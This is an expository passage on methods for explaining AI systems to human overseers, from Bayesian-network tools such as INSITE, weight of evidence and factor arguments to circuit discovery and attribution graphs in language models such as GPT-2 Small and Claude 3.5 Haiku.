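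This check takes only one more computation, and it detects the empty explanation above. The program selected nothing, so the check removes both test results, and the probability falls from 100 to 6 per cent. The drop shows that something is missing, but not which findings to add. INSITE's term for a selection that passed was "sufficient". This is weaker than sufficiency in the sense used for the loan, because the check only removes the other findings. If they had taken different values, the conclusion might still have changed.

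Chajewska and Draper proposed a measure in 1998, also described by Šutovský, that turns the same idea into a score. The score is 1 if the selected findings alone reproduce the posterior and 0 if they leave the probability at the prior. Unlike a list of impacts, it would show an overseer how much of the belief change the selected findings account for. The six published probabilities aren't enough to calculate the score for findings 3, 4 and 6, because removing findings one at a time doesn't show the effect of those three alone.

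In *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks*, Koopman and Renooij (2021) search the combinations of findings for sets that are sufficient in the strict sense, meaning that the most probable value of the target stays the same whatever the other findings are. They start from the full evidence and work down to smaller sets. If a set is not sufficient, none of its subsets can be, so the search for sufficient sets can skip them. The same search finds the smallest changes to the evidence that would have produced the answer the user expected. In an example with four findings, it needed 39 of the 60 possible computations, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of findings.

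### Weight of evidence

The measures so far compare two probabilities of the target. Weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, instead compares how well two hypotheses predict a finding. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950. Good also proved that if the alternative to a hypothesis is simply that it is false, weight of evidence is the only measure, apart from the choice of logarithm, that meets three conditions:

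- It depends only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.
- The posterior depends only on the prior and this measure.
- The measure of two findings together is the measure of one plus the measure of the other, given the first.

The third condition makes a balance sheet possible. In 1984, Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones proposed listing the findings for a diagnosis, such as a peptic ulcer, on one side and the findings against it on the other, each with its weight. The prior log-odds plus all the weights equal the posterior log-odds exactly. Differences in probability do not add up like this. In the example with six findings, removing the supporting findings one at a time lowers the probability by 9, 5 and 1 percentage points, and removing the conflicting ones one at a time raises it by 7, 6 and 1. These differences imply a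 net rise of 1 point, but the probability actually rose by 10.3.

The words "given the first" in the third condition are easy to overlook. Suppose two screens in the operating theatre show the same airway pressure reading, and a program treats them as two findings. High pressure has a weight of 1.26 for a kinked tube, as before. Whichever screen the program counts first gets 1.26. The other gets zero, because it tells us nothing new. The total is right, but the order decides which screen gets the credit. (Removing one screen at a time would give both an impact of zero.)

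To avoid choosing an order, we could weigh each finding as if it came last. In the six-finding example, this gives base-10 log-odds weights of 0.03, 0.15 and 0.31 for the supporting findings and −0.17, −0.03 and −0.15 for the conflicting ones. These add up to 0.14, but the log-odds rose by 0.37. The two numbers would agree if the findings were independent once the target is known, so some of the findings must overlap or interact. An overseer who added up the six weights would therefore get the wrong posterior.

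As with the pressure and carbon dioxide readings, the ranking depends on the scale. In log-odds, finding 2 counts for slightly more than finding 6 (0.151 compared with 0.148). If we rerun the automatic procedure on this scale, only findings 3 and 4 pass at α = 0.5. The program then lowers α to 0.45 and lists four findings, including finding 2.

### An explanation method built on weights

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use weight of evidence to explain models that choose among many classes. A doctor gains little from the evidence for flu against a thousand other diseases at once, so their method rules out the alternatives in steps. For example, it might first explain why the model favours viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then why it favours flu over other viral diseases. At each step the program does the following:

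1. It splits the remaining classes in two, keeping the predicted class on one side. It uses a natural division if there is one. Otherwise it looks for a split that the evidence strongly supports and that leaves about half the classes on each side.
2. It computes the prior log-odds between the two sides.
3. It computes the weight of each input, or of each group of related inputs, given those it has already counted.
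4. It shows the prior, the weights and their total.

To keep the display short, the program can show only weights above 2 or below −2, a rule of thumb from Good. In natural logarithms, a weight of 2 means that the evidence is about 7.4 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. But five independent symptoms with a weight of 1.5 each would all be hidden, although together they multiply the odds by about 1,800. An overseer could still notice that evidence is missing, because the total would be much larger than the sum of the weights shown.

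Showing the prior separately can make an unexpected prediction easier to follow. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a model classifies a breast tumour as malignant. The prior, the radius and the area all count slightly against malignancy, but the evidence from concavity and compactness outweighs them.

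The method requires the probability of each input under each class, which many models don't compute. For those models, the program must fit a second model to the first one's predictions and take the weights from the second. If the second model matches the first poorly, the explanation is unfaithful even if the weights add up. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how well the program estimates weights from limited data, but both models in that test treated the inputs as independent given the class. The test therefore didn't measure the error that results when the second model makes wrong assumptions.

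They also watched ten machine-learning practitioners use the method. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants answered questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle, using 59 features such as length and tone. Seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. Participants could still answer questions in the main task that depended on the priors, perhaps because the display already accounted for them. Two gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative feature value. With the step-by-step explanations, seven of the ten accurately explained why the model had ruled out certain categories.

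These participants build models for a living and still found the priors hard. An anaesthetist or a loan officer may well find them harder. The study had no comparison group, and its questions were about why the model made a prediction, so it doesn't show whether weights help anyone notice that a prediction is wrong.

### Facts that nobody has observed

All these measures rank facts the system already has. An overseer may also want to know whether a missing fact, such as the result of a test nobody has ordered, could overturn the conclusion. Kwisthout's *Explainable AI using MAP-independence* introduced a way to check this. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) value is the most probable value of the target given the evidence. A conclusion is MAP-independent of an unobserved variable if it would stay the most probable whatever value that variable turned out to have.

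In Kwisthout's example, an unobserved variable is in its default state with probability 0.6 and in a fault state with probability 0.4. The hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 in the default state and 0.3 in the fault state. Its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the program concludes that it is false. If someone checks the variable and finds no fault, the probability rises to 0.6 and the conclusion reverses. The original conclusion therefore depends on nobody having checked, although most people would expect a check that finds nothing wrong to leave it unchanged.

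Unobserved variables can also matter only in combination. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (Kwisthout, 2022) gives an example in which learning the value of either of two variables alone leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 0.44 or below, but learning that both are true raises it to 0.6. A program that tests one variable at a time would report that neither matters, much as leave-one-out missed the two diseases.

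With k yes-or-no variables there are 2ᵏ combinations of values to check, and finding the most probable conclusion for each can be hard. Kwisthout proved that the problem is intractable in general, but it is manageable for one or a few variables if the program can find the most probable conclusion quickly. *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks* (Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster search. Once the program finds a set of variables that can change the conclusion, it doesn't need to test any larger set that contains it, because the larger set can change the conclusion too. If no combination of the unobserved variables can change the conclusion, the evidence is a sufficient set in the strict sense, with the unobserved variables as the free inputs.

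Renooij (2022), in *Relevance for Robust Bayesian Network MAP-Explanations*, suggests using this kind of analysis to tell users how robust a conclusion is. A yes-or-no answer about relevance is a crude guide to robustness. A scan that could lower the probability of a disease from 95 to 51 per cent counts as irrelevant, while one that could lower it from 51 to 49 counts as relevant. A result that occurs in one patient in a million counts as much as a common one. An overseer deciding whether to order a test also needs to know how likely the result is to reverse the conclusion. In Kwisthout's first example that chance is 60 per cent, but the overseer would learn only that the variable is relevant.

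## Finding the chains of reasoning that link evidence to a conclusion

In the ASIA network, an abnormal chest X-ray raises the probability of lung cancer from 5.5 to 49 per cent. If a test then rules out tuberculosis, the probability rises to 53 per cent. A list of findings would give the X-ray as the main support and the absence of tuberculosis as a minor one, but a doctor might wonder why tuberculosis is on the list. The two diseases are independent in ASIA, so without the X-ray, ruling out tuberculosis wouldn't change the probability of lung cancer. The negative test matters only because it removes one possible cause of the abnormal X-ray, and the list doesn't show this connection.

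A list also can't distinguish between several routes from the same finding to the same conclusion. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) gives the example of bronchitis and breathlessness. Bronchitis causes breathlessness directly. It is also evidence that the patient smokes, which makes lung cancer more likely, and lung cancer causes breathlessness too. A score for each finding shows that bronchitis matters, but not which route matters more. A doctor who thinks the network exaggerates the danger of smoking needs to know this, because the objection affects only the route through smoking.

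### When a chain can carry evidence

A chain of reasoning can run along the arrows or against them, but observations can block it. Kyrimi and colleagues set out the rule, known as d-separation, which depends on how the arrows meet at each variable in the middle of the chain:

- If the arrows pass through the variable, or both lead away from it, evidence gets past unless someone has observed the variable. Bronchitis is evidence of smoking and so of lung cancer. But a doctor who already knows that the patient smokes learns nothing more about lung cancer from the bronchitis.
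- If both arrows lead into the variable, evidence gets past only if someone has observed the variable or one of its effects. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both lead into "tuberculosis or lung cancer". A doctor therefore learns nothing about lung cancer from a tuberculosis test until there is an X-ray or a report of the patient's breathing.

This rule removes only the chains that carry nothing. A large network can still have an enormous number of open chains, so a program has to choose which to show.

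### How the older programs choose

INSITE, the program that explained ALARM's output, starts with the open chains from each important finding to the target. It compares the probabilities of every variable on a chain before and after the evidence. If any variable's probabilities have barely changed, INSITE drops the whole chain, because little evidence can have passed through that variable. It makes an exception for a variable with two arrows leading into it if the user has observed that variable or one of its effects. Such a variable can connect its two causes even if its own probabilities barely change.

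The comparison uses all the findings at once, so opposing findings can cancel out. If one reading increases the probability of raised stress hormones and another reduces it by the same amount, the probability doesn't change, and INSITE drops both chains. This fairly describes the net effect, but the overseer won't learn that the conclusion would change if either reading were wrong.

INSITE then tests each arrow in the remaining chains by deleting it and recomputing the target's probability with the evidence (the posterior) and without it (the prior). If the posterior changes and the prior hardly does, the arrow was carrying evidence and stays in the explanation. If neither changes much, INSITE leaves the arrow out. If the prior changes a lot, the result is hard to interpret, because the deletion has altered more than the effect of the evidence.

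According to Suermondt and Cooper, INSITE explains mainly through a diagram of the network, and a separate window gives the steps of a chain in words. Lacave and Díez write that the diagram highlights chains that agree with the result and shades those that conflict with it. They consider computing time INSITE's main weakness, since it grows exponentially with the number of variables and arrows. They also note that INSITE works with any algorithm for updating the probabilities. This is convenient, but it means that a chain describes how the network's variables depend on one another, not the steps the computer took.

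BANTER, the teaching program for medical students (Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn, 1997), scores each chain by its weakest link. It measures how far a finding, taken alone, moves each variable in the chain, and uses the smallest movement as the chain's strength. By default it considers only chains shorter than seven steps. It shows at most five for each finding, choosing shorter ones when several are equally strong.

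In one example, a 41-year-old woman has acute abdominal pain and tenses her abdominal muscles when a doctor presses on them, a sign called guarding. The evidence raises the probability of gallstones from 12.8 per cent to 22.7 per cent. BANTER identifies guarding and age as the important findings and gives a path linking each to gallstones. Gallstones cause an inflamed gallbladder, which causes guarding, while age influences gallstones directly. A medical student can check each link against a textbook.

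However, the weakest-link score can be badly wrong. Suppose a finding strongly affects two variables, A and B. B has a large effect on the target and A has almost none. The finding, A and the target have all changed a lot, so the path through A gets a high score even though nearly all the influence went through B. INSITE's arrow test would reveal this, because deleting the arrow from A to the target would change almost nothing. In an earlier post, *Trying to approximate Statistical Models as Scoring Tables*, Sevilla calls the weakest-link measure "somewhat ad-hoc".

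BANTER can also list a finding that has no path to explain it, because it ranks each finding as if it were the only one observed but searches for paths given all the findings. For example, if guarding affected the probability of gallstones only through an inflamed gallbladder, and a scan had already confirmed the inflammation, guarding could still appear on the list without a path. Haddawy and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect it to be rare, because observable variables usually lie at the ends of a network, not in the middle.

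The program by Kyrimi and colleagues starts with the target's Markov blanket (its parents, its children and its children's other parents) instead of searching for whole chains. From these it keeps the unobserved variables that lie on an open path from an important finding. It reports how much each one has changed, and then which findings changed it.

For the injured patient at risk of a clotting failure, this leaves two of the eleven variables in the blanket, the supply of oxygen to the tissues and the severity of the injuries. The probability that the oxygen supply is normal has risen from about 75 to 95 per cent, and the probability that the injuries are in the worst category has risen from about 15 to 49 per cent. These two changes are easier to take in than the list of seven findings, and a doctor can act on them. For example, a doctor who sees the oxygen supply get worse will know that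 the main reason for reassurance no longer holds.

However, the program leaves out everything further from the target. In the chain from a kinked breathing tube to a fast heart rate, it would report the carbon dioxide but omit the stress hormones, which may be the step the anaesthetist is missing. Kyrimi and colleagues also describe a method by Leersum that doesn't depend on closeness to the target. It looks for the smallest set of links whose removal would disconnect the evidence from the target, and reports the variables on those links.

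### Factor arguments

INSITE and its successors can't properly explain how chains interact. For example, a negative tuberculosis test changes the probability of lung cancer only if the X-ray result is also known, so an explanation has to present the two findings together. Sevilla developed factor arguments partly to decide when this is necessary.

The earlier post gives AI oversight as the motive. People should be able to check, for example, whether a system's hiring decisions depend on prejudice or its diagnoses on faulty logic. In a Bayesian network the builders have already named the concepts, so the remaining problem is to describe how the network combines them. Sevilla concedes that methods that work there may not transfer to messier systems.

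A factor is a table that assigns a number to each combination of its variables' values. Each probability table in a Bayesian network is a factor, and so is an observation, which assigns 1 to the observed value and 0 to the others. A factor argument is a diagram that leads from one or more observations through the network's tables and variables to the target. It may follow a single path or join several.

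Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, calculate the influence of an argument one table at a time. Each table takes in what the argument has established so far, its premises, and gives a conclusion about the next variable. The step effect on a value of that variable is

step effect = Σ (table × premises) / Σ table

Both sums run over the other variables in the table. The numerator combines the table with the premises, much as an ordinary update would. Dividing by the denominator removes what the table would imply without any premises, leaving only the evidence's contribution.

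The case of the abnormal X-ray and the negative tuberculosis test takes two steps:

1. **From the X-ray to "tuberculosis or lung cancer".** In ASIA, the X-ray is abnormal in 98 per cent of patients who have at least one of the diseases and in 5 per cent of those who have neither. The bottom line is 1 in both cases, because a patient's X-ray is either normal or abnormal. The step effect is therefore 0.98 for "true" and 0.05 for "false". Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.9515 and 0.0485.
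2. **From there to lung cancer.** The premises are the result of the first step and the absence of tuberculosis. Without tuberculosis, "tuberculosis or lung cancer" is true exactly when the patient has lung cancer. The bottom line is the same for both values and cancels out. Lung cancer therefore gets 0.9515 for "present" and 0.0485 for "absent".

The effect of the whole argument is the result of the last step. If several steps lead to the same variable, the program multiplies their effects. To rank arguments, it converts the effect into a strength:

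strength = ln (effect on the chosen value / average effect on the other values)

Here the strength is ln(0.9515/0.0485) = 2.98. A positive number supports the chosen value and a negative one counts against it.

Sevilla defines an argument's strength as the log-odds it would produce if we started out indifferent, which for two values means odds of 1 to 1. The figure of 0.9515 is therefore the probability of lung cancer from that starting point, not from the actual prior. A strength of 2.98 multiplies the odds by 19.6. In ASIA, the prior probability of lung cancer is 5.5 per cent, or odds of 0.058, and multiplying by 19.6 gives odds of 1.14, or a probability of 53 per cent. Here the strength is exactly the weight of evidence of the two findings together.

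### Showing two chains together or apart

In the simplest example of findings that need each other, two possible causes, A and B, are independent and each true half of the time, and a result C is true exactly when both are. The prior probability of C is one quarter, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning only that A is true raises the probability to one half, or odds of 1 to 1, which triples the odds. Learning only that B is true has the same effect.

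If A and B are both true, C is certain. If we treated the two arguments as independent, we would multiply their effects to get 9 to 1, and the odds of C would be only 9 to 3, a probability of 75 per cent. Two separate sentences, each describing moderate support for C, would therefore leave the reader with too low a probability and wouldn't explain why C is certain.

Sevilla therefore treats two arguments as independent if the product of their effects equals the effect of the combined argument. Few pairs meet this condition exactly, so the program allows a difference in log-odds up to a threshold, using the largest difference for any value of the target. In the example of bronchitis and breathlessness, the difference is at most 0.03. Treating the two routes as independent changes the odds by no more than about 3 per cent, so the program can present them separately.

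The X-ray and the tuberculosis test are far from independent. The formula gives the X-ray alone a strength of 0.64 and the negative test alone a strength of zero. If they were independent, their combined strength would be 0.64, but it is 2.98. The gap of 2.33 is far above the threshold of 0.5 that Sevilla uses in other examples, so the two findings go into one argument.

### Selecting the arguments

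The selection works as follows:

1. Find every path from a finding to the target that visits no variable twice, and discard those that run through another observed variable.
2. Join the paths in all possible combinations.
3. For each combination, try every way of splitting it into smaller arguments. If some split gives nearly the same effect as the whole, there is no need to show the combination as one argument. Otherwise, keep it.
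4. Remove any argument that is part of a larger one on the list.
5. Sort the rest by strength, ignoring the sign, and show the strongest few.

Because the list is sorted without regard to sign, a strong argument against the conclusion can come first. The list is also shorter than one with a separate entry for every path, because the program lists paths together only when they interact.

The search soon becomes slow because the number of paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. The program limits both the length of the paths and how many it can combine. For one ALARM example, Sevilla allowed paths of up to seven steps and combinations of up to three paths. With these limits, the program may never try the combination that matters. To compensate, it checks the final arguments in pairs and merges any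 that depend on each other, but this doesn't restore the guarantees of the full search.

### Turning an argument into sentences

The program states the findings first and then writes one sentence for each step, using "causes" if the step follows an arrow and "is evidence that" if it runs against the arrow. For the lung cancer argument, it writes roughly that the X-ray is abnormal and the patient does not have tuberculosis, that the X-ray is strong evidence of tuberculosis or lung cancer, and that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, is strong evidence of lung cancer.

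The verb "causes" is accurate only if the arrow is causal, and a Bayesian network doesn't require that. If the builders drew an arrow from grey hair to heart disease because the two tend to occur together, the program would write that grey hair causes heart disease. An overseer might then reject a sound prediction or, worse, believe that grey hair causes heart disease.

When one possible cause affects how likely another is, the program can also use a contrastive form. It first gives the conclusion it would have reached without knowing about the rival cause, and then explains how the new fact changes that conclusion. A third form, the overview, leaves out the steps and keeps only the findings and the conclusion. In the lung cancer case, it lists the two findings and concludes that the disease is present, although the probability is only 53 per cent.

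Sevilla and colleagues replace the numbers with words according to the size of the change in log-odds:

| Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Word |
|---|---|---|
| above 10 | more than 22,000 | certainly |
| 1 to 10 | 2.7 to 22,000 | strongly |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 2.7 | moderately |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.6 | weakly |
| below 0.1 | less than 1.1 | tenuously |

The word "strongly" covers too wide a range. It can describe a finding that triples the odds, which might justify another test, or one that multiplies them by 20,000, which might justify an operation.

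The text can also become long. One ALARM argument in Sevilla's paper takes seven sentences to get from four readings to the conclusion that the breathing tube is in the gullet, and from there to a conclusion about blood flow through the lungs. An anaesthetist in the middle of an emergency would probably read only the sentence about the gullet.

### Checking the arguments against the network

If the program has found the right arguments and measured their effects correctly, multiplying the prior odds by all of those effects should give the network's posterior. Both papers test this by comparing the result with that of message passing, an algorithm in which neighbouring variables and tables exchange numbers until the numbers stop changing. Message passing is exact for networks without loops and approximate for the rest.

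Sevilla and colleagues tested the method on seven networks of between 5 and 37 variables. For each network, they chose the findings and target at random 200 times, and they joined at most two paths at a time. The mean error in the probability ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 across networks. The rank correlation, which measures how well two methods agree on the order of the results, was at least 0.92. Computing time rose steeply with network size, and they recommend the method for networks of about 20 variables, which excludes the 37-variable ALARM network.

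A correlation of 0.92 looks better than it is. Every estimate starts from the correct prior, and a prior is often close to the posterior anyway. In Sevilla's 2021 test on ASIA, repeating the prior and ignoring the evidence came within about 5.5 percentage points of the right answer half of the time. That test also measured the average error of this crude method:

| Network | Error in | Using the arguments | Repeating the prior |
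|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | probability | 7.8 points | 17.2 points |
| ASIA | log-odds | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| ALARM | probability | 8.6 points | 22.4 points |
| ALARM | log-odds | 2.01 | 2.06 |

The arguments clearly help when measured in probability, but when measured in log-odds they are hardly better than ignoring the evidence in ALARM. This is because a large error in log-odds makes little difference to a probability near 0 or 1. An error of 2.01 could turn a risk of 1 in 1,000 into 1 in 130, a difference of less than one percentage point that might well change what an anaesthetist does. Log-odds also determine the order of the arguments and the choice of words.

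Sevilla and colleagues call their definition of the step effect "purely heuristic", with no clear meaning of its own in probability theory. They also found that the method tends to overstate the strength of arguments, and leave explaining this to further work. An earlier version, described in Sevilla's post, had a similar problem. Its typical error was 0.15 in log-odds on ASIA but about 0.5 on a larger network called CHILD, and Sevilla couldn't find the cause.

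The lung cancer example shows one source of error. The step effect uses only the table for the current step, and the table for "tuberculosis or lung cancer" doesn't include how common either disease is. When nobody has tested for tuberculosis, the formula in effect treats it as present in half of all patients, but the true figure in ASIA is about 1 per cent. The table below compares the formula with a full calculation from ASIA's probabilities.

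| Evidence for lung cancer | Odds multiplied by, according to the formula | Odds multiplied by, according to ASIA |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray alone | 1.9 | 16.4 |
| No tuberculosis alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 19.6 | 19.6 |

According to the formula, an abnormal X-ray alone would raise the probability of lung cancer to only 10 per cent, whereas the network gives 49 per cent. The formula underestimates the X-ray's effect because it assumes that tuberculosis is a likely alternative. It then greatly overestimates the effect of the negative test, which appears to multiply the odds by ten but actually multiplies them by 1.2.

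Because of this, the published contrastive explanation says that the absence of tuberculosis makes lung cancer "strongly more certain". In the network, ruling out tuberculosis raises the probability from 49 to 53 per cent, which counts as a weak effect on the program's own scale. With the correct numbers, the gap in the independence test would also shrink from 2.33 to 0.18, below the threshold of 0.5, so the program would no longer need to show the two findings together. Scaling down all the strengths wouldn't solve the problem, since the formula makes the X-ray's strength too low and the tuberculosis test's too high.

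### What the overseer can rely on

The doctor can still use an explanation like this to check the network's links, because every argument follows links that exist in the network. An argument whose path is fully blocked has a strength of zero. If the text connects bronchitis to lung cancer through smoking, the network contains that connection, and the doctor can judge whether it makes medical sense. A wrong link is worth reporting to the builders, whatever strength the program gives it.

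The order of the arguments is less reliable, especially when their strengths are close. Words such as "strongly" are even less reliable, so the doctor should take the probability from the network itself rather than estimate it by combining these words. A finding that appears in no argument may still have had an influence, because the limits on length and combinations may have excluded its path.

A program could warn the overseer when the posterior implied by the displayed arguments doesn't match the network's, since it already has the network's posterior and can calculate the other. For the X-ray alone, it would show 49 per cent next to 10 per cent, and the doctor would know not to trust the stated strength. A close match would be less informative, because errors in different arguments can cancel out.

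INSITE's arrow test avoids this mismatch by recomputing the target's probability in the network itself. The test is slow and can't always separate the effect of the evidence from a change in the prior, but its numbers come from the model that the overseer has to judge. One compromise would be to use the faster method to find a few candidate arguments, then check each by deleting its arrows one at a time.

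None of these comparisons measures whether an explanation helps someone find a fault. In an early post, Sevilla suggests testing this more directly by deliberately putting mistakes into a network and seeing whether users can identify them.

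## Finding the few internal connections that produce a behaviour

INSITE tested an arrow by deleting it and recomputing the probability, and researchers test the connections inside a neural network in much the same way. They are looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that can reproduce a given behaviour without the rest. An anaesthetist can understand an arrow that INSITE keeps, such as the one from carbon dioxide to stress hormones, but when a program keeps a connection between two parts of a language model, someone still has to work out what passes along it.

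Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block of units that processes each token separately. The heads and MLPs add their results to a running list of numbers for each token, and every later layer reads from that list, so almost every component is connected to every later one. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has about 32,000 connections between its heads and MLPs.

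### Removing connections one at a time

Researchers test a connection with activation patching, which replaces the number it carries on one prompt with the number it carries on another. They replace the number instead of cutting the connection because the receiving component needs some number as input. If the output hardly changes, the connection wasn't carrying anything that matters to the difference between the two prompts.

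Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this test into a search program called ACDC. One of their examples is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. The search works as follows:

1. The researchers collect many prompts of this kind and a matching set without the pattern. Here the matching sentences have a first year ending in 01, which rules out hardly any completion.
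2. The program runs the model on the matching set and stores the values that the connections carry.
3. Starting at the output, it overwrites one connection with its stored value.
4. It measures how far the probabilities for the next token now are from those of the intact model, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the removal has increased this distance by less than a threshold τ, the connection stays off. Otherwise the program restores it.
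5. It goes on to the next connection, working back from the output to the input.

ACDC applies the deletion algorithm for inputs to connections, with a threshold instead of a proof. It kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand, so the program can save them work. The match is weaker evidence that these are the right connections, because the researchers had also used patching.

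The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. With τ = 0.01, a thousand removals that each add 0.005 to the distance from the full model would all pass, and the circuit would end up at a distance of 5.

The result also depends on the replacement values. On two tiny test models, ACDC did poorly with values from other prompts but recovered the known circuits perfectly with zeros. However, a component may never output zero in normal use, so replacing its output with zero may make later layers behave abnormally. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared the two methods in pretrained language models, and they disagreed completely about the same neurons. The order in which the program tried the connections also changed the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' tests.

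Even a correct list of connections may reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models from three families. When circuits were built from whole attention heads and MLPs, those for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. When circuits were built from single neurons, they were specific to a task but changed from one example of it to the next.

### Attribution graphs

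A single neuron in a language model can respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using units that are easier to name. The second network has millions of these units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital". The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, had up to 30 million features.

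The substitution is imperfect. In a smaller research model, the version with features chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.) To explain a particular output, the researchers correct for the mismatch and build an attribution graph:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record which features are active.
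2. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and keep the attention heads looking at the same tokens as in the original run. The corrected model's output now matches the original's exactly.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes directly to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
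4. They convert the contributions to shares, multiply the shares along each path to the output, and add up the paths. For example, a feature that supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 40 per cent of the input to the output, has an influence of 0.2 by that path. If it also supplies 10 per cent directly, its influence is 0.3.
5. They remove the nodes and connections with the least influence.
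6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for 80 per cent of the influence on the output. The table shows the effect of this setting for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

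| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Fifty-five nodes are still too many for an overseer with a few minutes, so the grouping in step 6 is very important. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. Their published diagrams have only a few boxes each. They deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts such as "this is a maths problem". The completeness of 0.70 therefore applies to the 55 nodes, not to the diagram most people would look at.

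### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the published graphs explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to "36+59=". Some features respond to the last digits of the two numbers, and others to their approximate size. They feed into paths that run side by side:

- On one path, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5".
- On another, "about 30" and "about 59" lead to a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. A third path works with intermediate precision.

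The paths combine near the output, where a feature for sums ending in 95 promotes the answer 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers tested this by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the same size, but its last digit was now that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The test supports the claim that separate paths handle the last digit and the size, but the graph doesn't predict the model's exact answer after its features are changed.

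### What an attribution graph hides

An error node has no inputs, so an overseer can't trace where its contribution comes from. In one test, the model refused a request for a program to find passwords, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The feature network has seen few requests like this in training. The graph may therefore be least informative for unusual requests, which are often the ones an overseer needs to check.

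Because the method keeps the attention heads fixed, its graphs also don't explain the choices those heads make. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature for text following "(b)" was active, but it doesn't show why the model picked 1945, since the attention heads made that choice. The graphs leave out inactive features by default as well, although a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

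The features may also interact differently from the parts they replace. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the later feature of switching off the earlier one in the original model. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse many layers later.

In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same group reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The examples they published, such as 36 + 59, were successes, so a reader who has seen only those would overestimate how often the graphs give such insight.

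Labelling is another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the feature for the digits 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5", and they caught the mistake only because they could test it on every two-digit addition. Nobody can list every possible request for harmful help, so a label for those requests can't be checked as thoroughly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced tools for generating graphs for several openly available models and exploring them in a web viewer. But the researchers who invented the graphs say the graphs take considerable time and effort to understand, and an overseer could usually give them less of both.

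### Models trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a model with few enough connections to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models.

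They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, freezing every unit outside the circuit at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted equally well overall.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. The model could still do the tasks after everything outside the circuits was frozen, but it performed much worse when only the circuits were frozen.

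Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this should fail on long lists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cut-off is 0.1. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. The same two brackets among 40 tokens average 0.05, so the model closes only one of them. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a tidy diagram because the explanation revealed an error that nobody had been looking for. Overseers need explanations that can do this.

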